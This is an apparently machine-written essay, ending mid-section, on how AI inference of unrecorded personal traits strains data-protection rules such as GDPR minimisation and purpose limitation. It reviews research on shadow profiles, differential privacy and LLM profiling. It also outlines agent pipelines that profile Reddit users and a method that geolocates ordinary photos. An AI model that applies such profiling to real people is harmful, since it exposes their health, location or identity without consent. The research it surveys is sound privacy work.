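# Does restricting data collection still constrain AI that can infer what was not collected?

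## Rules on data going in and rules on conclusions coming out

Data protection law governs what organizations may do with information about people. Its basic ideas date from the 1970s, and most of them limit which facts an organization may gather, for what purpose, how long it may keep them and who else may see them. This approach rests on the assumption that a fact nobody gathers stays unknown, which held fairly well for paper files and early databases. Machine learning weakens that assumption because a model, a program that has drawn statistical patterns from many examples, can estimate a person's health, location, identity or beliefs from data that look harmless, such as a shopping history.

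An estimate of this kind is an inference, a conclusion about a person that goes beyond what the data record. Holder (2020), in *What We Don't Know They Know*, a law review article on European and Californian law, uses the scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt's definition of an inference as information about an identifiable person "created through deduction or reasoning rather than mere observation or collection". For example, a store makes an inference if it concludes that a customer is pregnant from a receipt for unscented lotion. Engineers also use the word in a different sense, for any run of a trained model. Attribute inference means deriving a trait, such as age, income or illness. Re-identification means linking a record without a name to the person it describes.

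Holder points out that insurers and government agencies drew inferences long before AI. Now more data is available, and drawing inferences from it is easier.

### Two principles and their origin

The best-known rules on data going in are in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Formally titled *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), it has applied since May 2018. Two of the principles listed in Article 5 matter most here.

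Article 5(1)(b) sets out the principle of purpose limitation. Organizations may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later use it in ways incompatible with those purposes. The article makes an exception for archiving in the public interest, research and statistics. Article 5(1)(c) sets out data minimization, which requires data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes it is used for.

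A furniture shop needs a buyer's address to deliver a sofa but doesn't need their date of birth, so data minimization bars the shop from asking for it. If the shop later wants to use the address for another purpose, such as estimating the buyer's income for a lender, purpose limitation applies. Unless the buyer consents or a statute authorizes the new use, the shop must decide whether it is compatible with the original one. Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists the factors the shop must weigh: the link between the two purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for the buyer, and safeguards such as encryption.

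The GDPR covers more than data collection. Article 4 defines "processing" as any operation on personal data, including collection, recording, combination, use and erasure. The European Commission's *Principles of personal data processing under the GDPR*, a plain-language guide for companies, likewise applies minimization to what a company processes as well as to what it collects. But what is "necessary" depends on the purpose, which the organization chooses. A company can therefore choose a purpose that requires a lot of data and argue that it needs all of it. The main check on this is the requirement that purposes be "specified" and "explicit".

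Both principles are older than the GDPR. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted privacy guidelines in September 1980. The collection limitation principle in its *Recommendation of the Council concerning Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy* (1980) calls for "limits to the collection of personal data" but does not specify those limits. It also calls for organizations to obtain data lawfully, fairly and, where appropriate, with the person's knowledge or consent. The neighboring paragraphs are closer to the modern rules. Under them, data should be relevant to its purposes, the organization should specify those purposes no later than the moment of collection, and later use should stay within those purposes or others "not incompatible" with them. The GDPR's drafters kept the phrase "not incompatible" almost word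 for word and turned the general call for limits into a test of necessity.

Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, trace the OECD's ideas to the "fair information practices" that American officials formulated in the 1970s. The United States applied these practices in earnest only to the federal government and credit reporting. European countries applied them to nearly everyone, first through national laws and then through a common directive in 1995, which the GDPR extended and backed with large fines. The OECD text mattered because so many governments had agreed to it. According to *Data Protection Principles for the 21st Century*, it became the foundation for most national data protection laws. When the OECD revised the guidelines in 2013, it saw no need to rethink the core principles.

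### Which data the rules cover

These rules apply only to personal data, which the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A person can be identifiable indirectly, through a location, an online identifier or a combination of traits. A table of purchases listed by customer number can therefore be personal data even if it contains no names.

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to special categories of personal data, commonly called sensitive data. These are data "revealing" a person's race or ethnicity, politics, religion, philosophical convictions or trade union membership, as well as genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data on health, sex life or sexual orientation. Processing them is unlawful unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The rule's scope depends heavily on what counts as "revealing".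 A model may be able to infer a pregnancy from a shopping history that does not mention it, and lawmakers in 2016 left open how strong the link between the data and the sensitive fact has to be.

The definitions could still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, under which some data would no longer count as personal even though somebody could use it to identify a person. The member states' governments rejected that part when they settled their negotiating position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the existing definition but allow some use of sensitive data for training AI under new safeguards (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The European Parliament had not yet adopted a position, so the 2016 wording stands for now.

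### The Target story

The standard illustration of the problem comes from the American retailer Target. *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (Duhigg, 2012), an article in the *New York Times Magazine*, describes how two Target marketers asked a company statistician, Andrew Pole, in 2002 whether he could work out that a customer was pregnant even if she did not want the company to know. Shopping habits are hard to change, but they become easier to change around the birth of a child. Because birth records are usually public, every retailer writes to new parents at once, so Target wanted to reach women earlier, in the second trimester.

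Target gave each shopper a code, the Guest ID, where it could, and linked it to the shopper's credit card and coupon use, surveys, refunds, help-line calls and website visits. It also linked demographic details such as age and estimated salary, and it could buy more, such as job history and reading habits. (Target declined to tell Duhigg which demographic data it actually collected or bought.) It had no record of who was pregnant, except for women who had told it by signing up for its baby-shower registry. According to Harvard's *Big Data and Retail*, Pole studied these women's purchases as their due dates approached and found, for instance, that they bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester. In Holder's account, which draws on Duhigg's later book, about 25 products together allowed Target to guess a shopper's trimester and estimate her due date.

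An angry father complained at a Target store in Minnesota that the company had sent his teenage daughter coupons for baby clothes. When the manager called some days later to apologize, the father apologized instead, because his daughter was pregnant.

The famous anecdote is weak evidence. In *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?*, Piatetsky (2014) quotes Eric Siegel, who chaired the conference where Pole had presented the project and who put Duhigg in touch with Pole. Siegel says the story is anonymous and its link to Pole's program is unsubstantiated. The daughter may have landed in the wrong marketing segment. Target also mixed baby products with unrelated ones to hide the targeting, so it is odd that a father noticed. Siegel makes a living promoting this kind of analysis and has some reason to play the scandal down. But the anecdote would be weak evidence even without his doubts,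 because a very poor model can make one correct prediction, and there is no count of the misses. The statistician Kaiser Fung, whom Piatetsky also quotes, suspects that Target mixed its offers because many of the coupon books went to women who were not pregnant.

Legal writers have been less careful. Holder opens with the anecdote and presents the program's role in it as fact. The anecdote is a journalist's account from 2012, not a measured result. Target has published no figures on how many women its program flagged or how many of them were pregnant.

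The Target story still illustrates the problem, whatever happened in Minnesota, because the method is sound in principle. A rule forbidding Target to ask customers about pregnancy would not have stopped this method. A shopper could not have protected herself by keeping silent either, because the pattern came from other women, who were on the baby registry. Those women were the reference population, the people from whose data a model learns how visible traits relate to hidden ones.

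### From collection to decision

Target's project also shows every step between a fact about a shopper and an action that affects her. The right-hand column below lists the kinds of rule that can apply at each step, whether or not any of them bound Target at the time.

| Step | At Target | Rules that can act here |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Tills, coupons and the website record what a shopper does | Data minimization; bans on gathering certain facts |
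| Storage | Staff link the records to a Guest ID and add outside data | Limits on keeping and combining data |
| Training | Pole looks for patterns in the purchases of registry members | Purpose limitation on reuse |
| Query | The program receives one shopper's recent purchases | Limits on which data a model may receive |
| Inference | It rates her as probably pregnant | Bans on deriving certain traits |
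| Output | Her name goes on a list for the marketing department | Limits on storing or releasing the conclusion |
| Decision | Target mails her coupons | Bans on certain uses; rights to an explanation or a human review |

Input-side controls apply at the first four steps and limit which data an organization collects, keeps, combines or uses to train or query a model. Model-side controls apply at the inference and output steps and limit what a model or service may infer, store as a conclusion or give to a user. Some of these are laws, and others are technical measures that a developer builds in. Decision rules apply at the end and govern what an organization may do to a person based on data or an inference, however it obtained them.

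These types of rules can overlap. Purpose limitation, for example, can forbid an inference indirectly. If estimating pregnancies is incompatible with the purpose of the purchase records, the company is not allowed to run the program on them. The table also shows one company doing everything, which is no longer typical. A developer may train a language model on text by millions of people, and a stranger may then paste in a few posts by someone neither of them has dealt with. A different party is then responsible for each step, and a strict limit on one may not restrict the others.

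Rules on input data and rules on decisions prevent different harms. Holder notes that organizations use inferences to judge creditworthiness, suitability for a job and insurance risk. A rule on decisions can protect an insurance applicant even after the insurer has drawn a conclusion, and even if that conclusion is wrong. It doesn't help someone who objects to the insurer knowing. Rules on input data are meant to give more protection by keeping the organization from knowing at all, so inference can undermine them most.

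### Two claims to keep apart

Some scholars, including Daniel Solove, argue that inference stops privacy law from working. For limits on collection, this could mean that a limit fails to keep a particular fact unknown, because someone can infer it from the remaining data, or that the limit makes no difference to how much anyone can infer. A limit that fails to keep one fact unknown can still reduce how much people can infer.

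An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose that 4 in every 100 of a retailer's female customers are pregnant, and the marketing department wants a list of 1,000 names. A random list would include about 40 pregnant women. Suppose a model that sees only purchases produces a list with 300, and a model that also sees web browsing and purchased demographic data produces one with 600. A rule that removes the browsing and demographic data fails in the first sense, because the retailer can still find more than seven times as many pregnant women as it would by chance, without having collected that fact. But the rule also halves the number of pregnant women the list exposes. Both lists are also far less accurate than one based on what customers told the retailer themselves, so inference has only partly replaced collection.

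A researcher can show that a model infers some of what a limit on data collection was meant to withhold by giving it only the permitted data and checking whether its guesses beat chance. Most of the striking demonstrations are of this type, but they do not settle whether the limit is useless. Showing that requires running the test twice on the same people and for the same trait, once with the restricted data and once with the fuller set, and finding little or no gap between the results.

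Better models complicate both comparisons. A stronger model may raise the 300 by inferring more from purchases alone, and if the 600 doesn't change, the limit loses its value. But the same model may also infer more from the fuller data, so the gap could persist or widen. Only testing can show which happens, and the answer may differ between pregnancy and, say, religion or a home address.

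## How a model works out what was never collected

A model that infers a hidden fact about a person draws on two kinds of data, and sometimes a third. It needs data about the person, such as her purchases, her posts or the websites she visits, because otherwise it can only produce an average that is the same for everyone. It also needs data on a reference population, such as the women on Target's baby registry, to connect her data with the hidden trait. Without a reference population, nothing would connect buying lotion with being pregnant. The model may also use outside records about the same person, such as a voter roll or a data broker's file, if someone has linked them to the data at hand, but it can make the inference without them.

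In *Facebook Shadow Profiles* (2022), Aguiar, Peukert and colleagues combined data on targets with data on a reference population in the traditional way. They had the 2016 browsing histories of about 5,000 Americans, along with survey answers on traits such as age, gender and income. Facebook can record a visit to any page that carries its "Like" or "Share" button, even if the visitor never clicks it and has no account. The researchers estimated that Facebook could follow 41% of its users' browsing time and 38% of everyone else's. They trained a model on 3,747 Facebook users, whose survey answers stood in for what people tell Facebook about themselves. They then applied it to 1,106 people who had not visited Facebook on their computers all year.

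*Plattformen wie Facebook können mehr als die Hälfte der Internetaktivität beobachten*, a German summary of the work by Ullrich, Peukert and colleagues, reports that the estimates were up to 65% correct. This is a modest result, since random guessing would answer a yes-or-no question correctly half the time. The non-users had left only about a tenth as many clicks per person as the users. The economists also excluded 136 people, about a tenth of the non-users, who never opened a page that Facebook could track and so left no data for the model.

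Labeled examples are the hard part of building such a system, because the builder must find people whose browsing and age are both on record, and must start again for each new trait. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make this step unnecessary for many traits. They learn to predict text from a huge body of writing, in which pregnant women discuss what they buy, patients describe symptoms and locals use the slang of their city. The reference population is, in effect, everyone who wrote or is described in that text. The models learn how what people write relates to their personal traits during general training, so a user can ask one to infer someone's religion or income without first gathering labeled records.

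*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks a chatbot to help her write to her manager for sick leave. She has not described her job, her health or how she gets on with her manager, but the model can plausibly guess all three from what it has learned about workplaces. The researchers' own software first extracts facts from a user's ChatGPT history, for example that the user woke up with a fever again and that she can still send a client some work tonight. It then combines them into conclusions that no message contains, such as that she may feel under pressure to work while ill, with a confidence of 78%. That percentage is the model's own rating, not a measured success rate.

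A rule that kept a company from collecting pregnancy records used to also deny it the examples it would need to learn to predict pregnancy. A company that rents access to a language model doesn't need those examples.

### Turning clues into a probability

An example with invented numbers shows how weak clues add up. Suppose that 2% of a shop's customers are pregnant and that the shop never asks about it. The odds that a random customer is pregnant are then 1 to 49. A purchase shifts those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the purchase is among pregnant customers than among the rest. If 30% of pregnant customers buy unscented lotion and 6% of the others do, lotion has a ratio of 5. Say that a vitamin supplement has a ratio of 4 and a large handbag a ratio of 3. For a customer who buys all three, the shop multiplies:

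1/49 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 60/49

Odds of 60 to 49 correspond to a probability of 60/109, or about 55%. The table shows how that probability changes for the same customer if the shop loses some of her data, and if a better model finds one more signal, with a ratio of 3, among her other purchases.

| Data the shop has on her | Older model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| All purchases | 60 to 49 (55%) | 180 to 49 (79%) |
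| All purchases except lotion | 12 to 49 (20%) | 36 to 49 (42%) |
| No purchases | 1 to 49 (2%) | 1 to 49 (2%) |

Deleting the lotion, the strongest signal, cuts the probability from 55% to 20%. The better model raises it back to 42% without any new data, recovering much of what the deletion removed. But the better model can also use its new signal on the complete record, where it reaches 79%. The deletion therefore still lowers the shop's estimate by about 36 points, as much as before.

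The outcome is different if the new signal is only a proxy for lotion, meaning permitted data that can stand in for it. A proxy adds nothing to a record that already includes lotion. The complete record stays at 55% and the reduced one still rises to 42%, so deleting lotion lowers the shop's result by only 13 points. Whether better models make a limit on data pointless therefore depends partly on whether they find new signals or substitutes for the missing data.

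Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signals are independent. Among pregnant customers, those who buy lotion must be no more likely than the others to buy the handbag, and the same must hold among customers who are not pregnant. In practice, purchases are correlated, so a shop that multiplied the ratios anyway would be too confident in its prediction. Correlation also makes deleting data less effective. If the same women always buy lotion and cotton wool together, deleting only the lotion purchases removes no information about who is pregnant. Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of data minimization in machine learning, call the number of features someone can access a naive measure of privacy risk because it ignores such correlations.

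### How far a better model can go

A better model cannot go on finding signals forever, because a customer's purchases hold only so much information about whether she is pregnant. Information theory makes this limit exact. Let S be the sensitive trait, X the data about the target that reach the model, and M(X) the model's output. The mutual information I(S; X) measures, in bits, how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about S, averaged over the whole population. The data processing inequality is:

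I(S; M(X)) ≤ I(S; X)

In words, a model's output cannot carry more information about a trait than the data the model received, because the trait can affect the output only through that data. If two customers have identical records, the model cannot tell them apart, even if one is pregnant and the other is not. If the shop has no purchase data, I(S; X) is zero, so the bottom row of the table stays at 2% for every model.

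The limit can be low even for a strong signal. If 2% of customers are pregnant, the uncertainty about whether a given customer is pregnant is about 0.14 bits. With the figures above, knowing whether each customer buys lotion removes about 0.008 bits, or 5% of that uncertainty, and no model that sees only lotion purchases can remove more. But this is an average over all customers, most of whom neither buy lotion nor are pregnant. For the few who do buy it, the probability of pregnancy rises from 2% to 9%. Some individuals can therefore be much more exposed than the average limit suggests. Staab and colleagues list the choice between average and worst-case risk among the open questions in measuring privacy.

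General knowledge does not raise the limit on what can be inferred from a message. Mutual information, as usually defined, already accounts for how messages and traits go together in the population, so it measures what an ideally informed reader could learn from the message. Training brings a language model closer to that reader. On this definition, Monteiro and colleagues can't be quite right when they suggest that a message like Alice's has low mutual information with the traits a model infers from it, and that outside knowledge makes those traits recoverable anyway. If the training text includes an article about Alice herself, that article counts as part of X, and deleting her messages does not remove it.

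Nobody knows how close current models are to the highest accuracy anyone could achieve for most traits. Researchers usually measure the risk in a dataset by training the best model they can to attack it and counting how often the model succeeds. As Staab and colleagues point out, this only approximates that limit, and it is unclear how closely. A failed attack therefore doesn't show that the data are safe from a later model.

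Researchers can occasionally estimate the limit of prediction without building a model, so the estimate doesn't depend on how good a model is. Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, did this for the next word in a Twitter user's posts. They measured how often runs of words recur in the user's earlier posts and used this to calculate the best success rate any method could reach with that text. For the average user it was about 53%, although people in the sample used about 5,000 different words. The figure is still an estimate from a limited sample of text.

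Outside records do raise the limit. If Z is a linked file, such as purchases from another store, then I(S; X, Z) is at least as large as I(S; X), and it is larger whenever Z reveals something about the trait that X does not. In the shop example, suppose the shop has deleted the lotion purchase and is back to odds of 12 to 49. If it then buys a file with one independent signal of ratio 5, the odds return to 60 to 49, which cancels the effect of the deletion.

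### Thirty-three bits

To link an outside record, someone has to establish that two records describe the same person. About 8.3 billion people are alive, and each bit of information halves the number of candidates. Since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion, only 33 bits are needed to single out one person on Earth.

A few ordinary facts supply most of those bits. Knowing that someone lives in a particular city of a million people provides about 13 bits, because roughly 1 person in 8,300 lives there. Sex adds 1 bit, the day and month of birth about 8.5, and the year of birth about 6. Together these facts provide almost 29 bits, and about 17 people in the city match all of them. If the target also has an occupation that 1 resident in 20 shares, on average fewer than one other person will match.

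The bits add up in this way only if the facts are independent. Being a student and being 20 years old overlap, so together they provide fewer bits than the sum of the two. An uncertain fact provides fewer bits than a certain one, but a model that guesses a writer's city and job from a few posts still contributes to identifying the writer. Naming the person behind a singled-out record also requires an outside record that contains the same facts and a name, such as a staff page or an electoral roll. But the calculation explains why removing names protects people so poorly, since many combinations of other facts can also supply 33 bits.

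### When other people's data give someone away

Refusing to take part may not protect a customer. In *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, an essay for Communications of the ACM, Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum argue that when a few people disclose a trait, they also expose everyone who resembles them in more visible ways. They call this the "tyranny of the minority", since a consenting minority in effect makes the choice for the majority. Their example is Target's baby registry. The more representative the people who consent are, the less any one person's refusal protects her.

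This argument applies fully to the reference population, since one woman staying off the registry does not change the likelihood ratio of lotion. It applies less to data about the target, because if a woman pays cash and carries no loyalty card, the shop has only its 2% average to go on. There is still a risk that other people supply data about her, which studies of "shadow profiles" test. A shadow profile is a file of inferred facts about someone who never gave them to the service and may not even have an account.

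Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012) showed in *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)* that a social network can infer which non-members know each other. They took the Facebook friendships of students at five American universities, treated some of the students as non-members and hid the links between them. They then used a model to predict these links from friendships among the members and the address books that some members had uploaded. Given one pair of non-members who were friends and one pair who were not, the model ranked the friends higher at least 85% of the time. However, the division into members and non-members was simulated, and the test covered only pairs with a member as a common contact.

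In *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon*, Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer (2014) predicted a more sensitive trait, sexual orientation, using 3.4 million public profiles from Friendster, a defunct social network. Friendster numbered accounts in the order people joined, so the researchers could treat late joiners as non-users, predict their orientation from friends who had joined earlier, and check the predictions against the late joiners' own profiles. In one simulation, where 60% of people had joined and 90% of those had shared their contacts, the model put 52% of the non-users who had a friend on the network in the correct one of six categories of gender and orientation. Always guessing "heterosexual man" would have come close, because heterosexual men made up 47% of the people with a stated orientation.

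In a separate test, Sarigol and colleagues took members who had stated their sexual orientation, hid it for a random share of them, and had the model predict it from the profiles around them. Lesbian women made up 2% of users. When the model labeled a woman a lesbian, it was right up to 60% of the time (its precision), but it found only 2% to 4% of the lesbian women (its recall). If members who keep their orientation private are similar, the method would miss nearly all the lesbian women among them and expose a few through their friends.

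In a later audit of a defunct network, *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, Garcia (2017) found that predictions about non-users improved as the network grew and as members shared more of their contact lists, and that each increased the effect of the other.

Garcia, Goel and colleagues (2018) repeated the exercise on a live service, using a very simple method, in *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*. To guess where someone lived before joining Twitter, they took the most common city among the person's friends who were already there and had probably shared their contacts. The median error was 69 kilometers, against 6,309 for a guess from randomly chosen users, and the city was exactly right 32% of the time. Random users come from all over the world, so the comparison makes the method look better than it is. A more serious weakness is that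 the researchers identified a person's friends from the people they mentioned in tweets after joining. Before then, Twitter would have had to rely on other people's address books, which also include contacts who aren't friends.

Bagrow and colleagues studied how accurately a person's words can, in principle, be predicted from their friends' posts. They collected about 31 million posts from 927 Twitter users and the 15 accounts each of them mentioned most. The posts of 8 or 9 contacts were enough to predict a user's next word as well as the user's own earlier posts did. Extrapolating to more contacts, they estimated that accuracy could reach at most 61% using contacts' posts alone and 64% using the user's posts as well. They concluded that a platform could keep about 95% of its achievable accuracy in predicting the words of someone who deletes her account.

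Most of the 95% figure reflects what users have in common. When the researchers replaced a user's contacts with random users, the limit on predicting the user's next word was still 51%, because everyone writes the same language and reacts to the same news. Real contacts add about 10 points to this baseline, and the user's own posts add another 3, so contacts supply roughly three quarters of what is specific to the person. The study tested prediction of words, however, not of traits such as religion or health. All 927 people were also active users in conversation with their contacts. As Bagrow and colleagues acknowledge, friends change what they write once someone has left, and old information goes out of date.

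These studies show that a platform could build such profiles, but Garcia cautions in Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice* that they don't show that any platform does.

### What differential privacy leaves open

The people in a reference population have a strong technical safeguard of their own, differential privacy. It requires whoever publishes statistics or trains a model to add random noise, so that no single record makes much difference to the result. Formally, a randomized procedure A satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set T of possible results,

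Pr[A(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ T]

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller ε means more noise. Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 women on a baby registry buy unscented lotion, and the shop wants to publish that count. One woman can change it by at most 1. With an ε of 0.1, the shop adds or subtracts a random number, typically around 10, which hides her contribution. Even for someone who knew every other entry on the registry, the published count would change the odds that she was on it by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.1.

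But a count of 3,000, plus or minus 10, still gives a rate of about 30%. Lotion's likelihood ratio is therefore still 5, and the shop can apply it to any customer, whether or not they are on the registry. Differential privacy is designed to hide whether one person's record went into the calculation while preserving the patterns that many records share. Those patterns are all the shop needs to make an inference about someone whose record was not included.

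Adding noise to the target's own record can hinder inference. Suppose that half of the time, each customer's loyalty card reports truthfully whether she bought lotion, and otherwise it reports the result of a coin toss. A report of lotion would then come from 40% of pregnant customers and 28% of the others, so its likelihood ratio would drop from 5 to about 1.4. This lowers I(S; X), the information the record carries about pregnancy, and no model can recover the lost information from the record. But the shop also loses its reliable record of what it sold to whom.

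People disagree about whether a conclusion drawn from population patterns violates privacy at all. Specialists in differential privacy have argued that it does not. In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) give the example of Mr. S, who is 40 and smokes. Medical research has established that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that he smokes can conclude that his risk is high. The research was complete before he was born and used no data about him. They write that to call this conclusion a privacy violation "is to define science to be a privacy attack".

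In a working paper on the 2020 US census, for which the Census Bureau had adopted differential privacy, Kenny and colleagues predicted the race of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their surnames and addresses. The predictions were as accurate with the protected census data as with the older data, and the group concluded that the new method might not protect everyone's privacy. Bun and colleagues replied that the result is consistent with the guarantee of differential privacy, because the census had revealed how names, places and ethnicity are related without revealing what any respondent had written on the form. The prediction for a voter changes if she moves to another neighborhood, so in their view it is not about her as an individual.

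According to Han and Wang's *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, differential privacy assumes that learning about one record from other, similar records does not violate privacy. The paper challenges this assumption and examines how much private information about an individual such reasoning can disclose, even when the answers satisfy differential privacy. Barocas and Nissenbaum reach a similar view from ethics. A company that can estimate a person's illness from her shopping does not need to re-identify her medical file. If companies become confident enough to act on such estimates, Barocas and Nissenbaum argue, inference threatens privacy as seriously as re-identification does.

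On the census, Bun and colleagues have the better case. A statistical agency can promise that a person's answers won't expose her, but unless it publishes nothing, it can't promise that nobody will learn anything about people like her. By their account, the bureau's older method was roughly equivalent to publishing nearly three quarters of the responses, so the newer method added real protection. But their argument defends the study of smokers better than it defends applying the findings to Mr. S. If an employer finds out that he smokes, looks up the risk and turns him down, one can object to the employer's use of the study to judge his health while accepting that the study itself was harmless.

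The smoking example is also persuasive partly because the inference is weak. Most people would not feel exposed by a raised risk that they share with every other smoker. But the argument would apply equally well to a model that inferred a particular man's cancer from his messages and was right 95% of the time, even though he would seem to have nothing left to keep private about his illness. That model would also rely on patterns from other people and would change its answer if his messages changed.

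## What experiments show models can infer from ordinary data

The best-known early experiment on inference used Facebook Likes, the clicks with which users endorse a band, a book or a friend's photo. In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel studied more than 58,000 Facebook users. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes how they condensed a table of about 55,000 different Likes to 100 summary numbers per user and predicted traits from those. *Toward Psychoinformatics*, an overview of computing methods in psychology, reports that they could predict sexuality, ethnicity and political attitudes in more than 80% of cases. That figure is a ranking score, meaning that given one Democrat and one Republican, the model could tell which was which that often, an easier task than labeling every user correctly. Predictions of personality were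 weaker, correlating with questionnaire results at between 0.29 and 0.43. Even a correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16% of the differences between people.

Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from their Likes and posts. The correlation between predicted and actual income was similar, at up to 0.43. Adding Likes and posts also improved predictions when the model already had a range of demographic facts about each person.

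Both groups had to train their models on labeled examples. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested how well language models infer personal traits without them. They gave nine models the comments of 520 users of the forum site Reddit and asked for eight traits of each user. In an example written to resemble the real comments, someone complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make that maneuver.

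Nobody had a record of the users' real traits, so the researchers read all 5,814 comments themselves and labeled the traits they could infer, which took about 112 hours. They kept the 1,066 labels they were fairly sure of. GPT-4's first guess matched 85.5% of these, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2%. It did best on sex (98%) and place of birth (93%) and worst on education (68%) and income (63%). Its 86% on location is more impressive than its 98% on sex because it had to name a place rather than choose from a short list. The labelers could use search engines and see which community each comment came from, such as one for Houston, while GPT-4 saw only the text.

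The 85.5% accuracy figure covers only facts that a careful human reader could also find. The labelers were reasonably certain of only about a quarter of the 4,160 possible facts (eight traits for each of 520 people), and wrong guesses about the rest didn't count against the models. The researchers had also picked communities where people were likely to reveal personal details. The study therefore shows that GPT-4 read comments about as well as a patient person, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 could infer most traits of most users.

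### Agents that build a profile

Newer systems also collect and sort the material. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoProfiler, which uses four copies of a language model with different jobs. One plans the work, one fetches a user's posts, one extracts personal details from ten posts at a time, and one removes duplicates and contradictions. No human has to specify in advance which traits to look for. In one example, a user's worry about fitting into a Miata, a small sports car, is a clue to his height.

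The paper's cleanest comparison uses 300 invented people, because their traits are known, with about 26 comments each. The table shows the share of traits each method got right. The first method is a conventional tool that looks for personal details in the text. The single-prompt method is the one Staab and colleagues used in 2023.

| Trait | Conventional tool | Single prompt, GPT-4 | AutoProfiler, GPT-4 | Single prompt, GPT-5 | AutoProfiler, GPT-5 |
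|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 21% | 69% | 81% | 72% | 85% |
| Income | 26% | 67% | 76% | 68% | 79% |
| Location | 30% | 80% | 88% | 85% | 90% |
| Occupation | 41% | 74% | 95% | 78% | 98% |
| Relationship status | 48% | 79% | 90% | 82% | 93% |

The conventional tool's low scores suggest that people seldom state these traits in a form that simple software can detect. On this test, replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5 added only 2 to 5 points to the single prompt's score, whereas dividing the work among agents added 5 to 22. Forecasts of what AI can infer therefore need to account for new software built around existing models as well as for new models.

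Results on real people are harder to check. Du and colleagues ran AutoProfiler on 250 very active Reddit users, who averaged 857 posts and comments each, and kept about 86 traits per user. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 1,000 inferences. The software had rated its confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 98% of these, and the researchers agreed with all of those. But they could only judge whether an inference followed from the posts, so they would have accepted a false one if a user had lied about, for example, being a nurse.

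Du and colleagues also used the Twitter accounts of 220 public figures, academics and doctoral students, after masking names, places and organizations in the tweets. Between 86% and 90% of the traits GPT-4 inferred were correct. The researchers checked the traits of academics and students against their web pages, but had another copy of GPT-4 check those of public figures using what it already knew about them. When asked to name the public figures from their profiles alone, GPT-4 succeeded 92% of the time. This is weak evidence about ordinary users, because GPT-4 had read about these people in training and the researchers had told it that each target was well known.

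### Voices and photographs

The models tested so far can infer much less from a voice recording than from text. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HearSay Benchmark*, assembled 22,064 audio clips, mainly from public lectures, and took the facts about the speakers from official biographies and existing speech datasets. They told 13 models to ignore the words and judge the speaker by sound alone. The nine models in their open-source group recognized gender 93% of the time on average, but their averages for the other seven traits ranged from 15% for education to 43% for health.

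Some models did better, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni-Flash, which was right about income 61% of the time and about education 58%. But to show that models beat random guessing, the researchers compared the best of the 13 models on each trait with chance. With so many models, one can beat chance because the answer it favors happens to be common. MERaLION, the second-best model on income, scored 52%, but the researchers found that its answers followed nearly the same pattern when it received no audio.

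The results for health are weaker still. The clips contained coughs, laughter and sighs, and the examples in the paper have only two possible answers, healthy and ill. No model reached 50%, so random guessing would have done about as well. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. For now, the experiment gives good evidence that models can infer gender and some evidence that they can infer accent, which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 54% of the time from several categories.

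*Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell where someone took an ordinary outdoor photo without the file's location data. The test used 525 photos from around the world and excluded famous landmarks and anything that directly stated the location. In the paper's method, GeoTrace, a model first lists clues such as plants, road markings and building styles, then searches the web and narrows its guess from country to city to street.

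Using Google's Gemini-3-Flash, GeoTrace placed 26% of the photos within 1 kilometer of the right spot and 58% within 25 kilometers, at about 17 cents per photo. The median error was 9 kilometers, but a few guesses on the wrong side of the world raised the mean to 521 kilometers. Using the smaller GPT-5-mini, GeoTrace placed 17% of the photos within 1 kilometer, compared with 8% when the researchers simply asked the same model for the location.

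Many of these ordinary photos contained strong clues. A sign was visible in 69% of the pictures that the model located to within a kilometer. One shopping street in Austin, Texas, was identifiable from its combination of three shops. Vegetation and climate mostly helped identify the general region. All but 46 of the photos came from existing public collections, so the models may also have seen some of them in training. Even so, a person who turns off location tracking and then posts a picture of her street has a real chance of revealing which street it is.

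### What an assistant's messages give away

In the experiments so far, someone was deliberately trying to profile a person. An AI assistant can also reveal a trait by accident when it writes to someone on its user's behalf. Suppose it books a hotel for a user with diabetes and asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies. The hotel can guess that the user has diabetes even though the message never mentions it.

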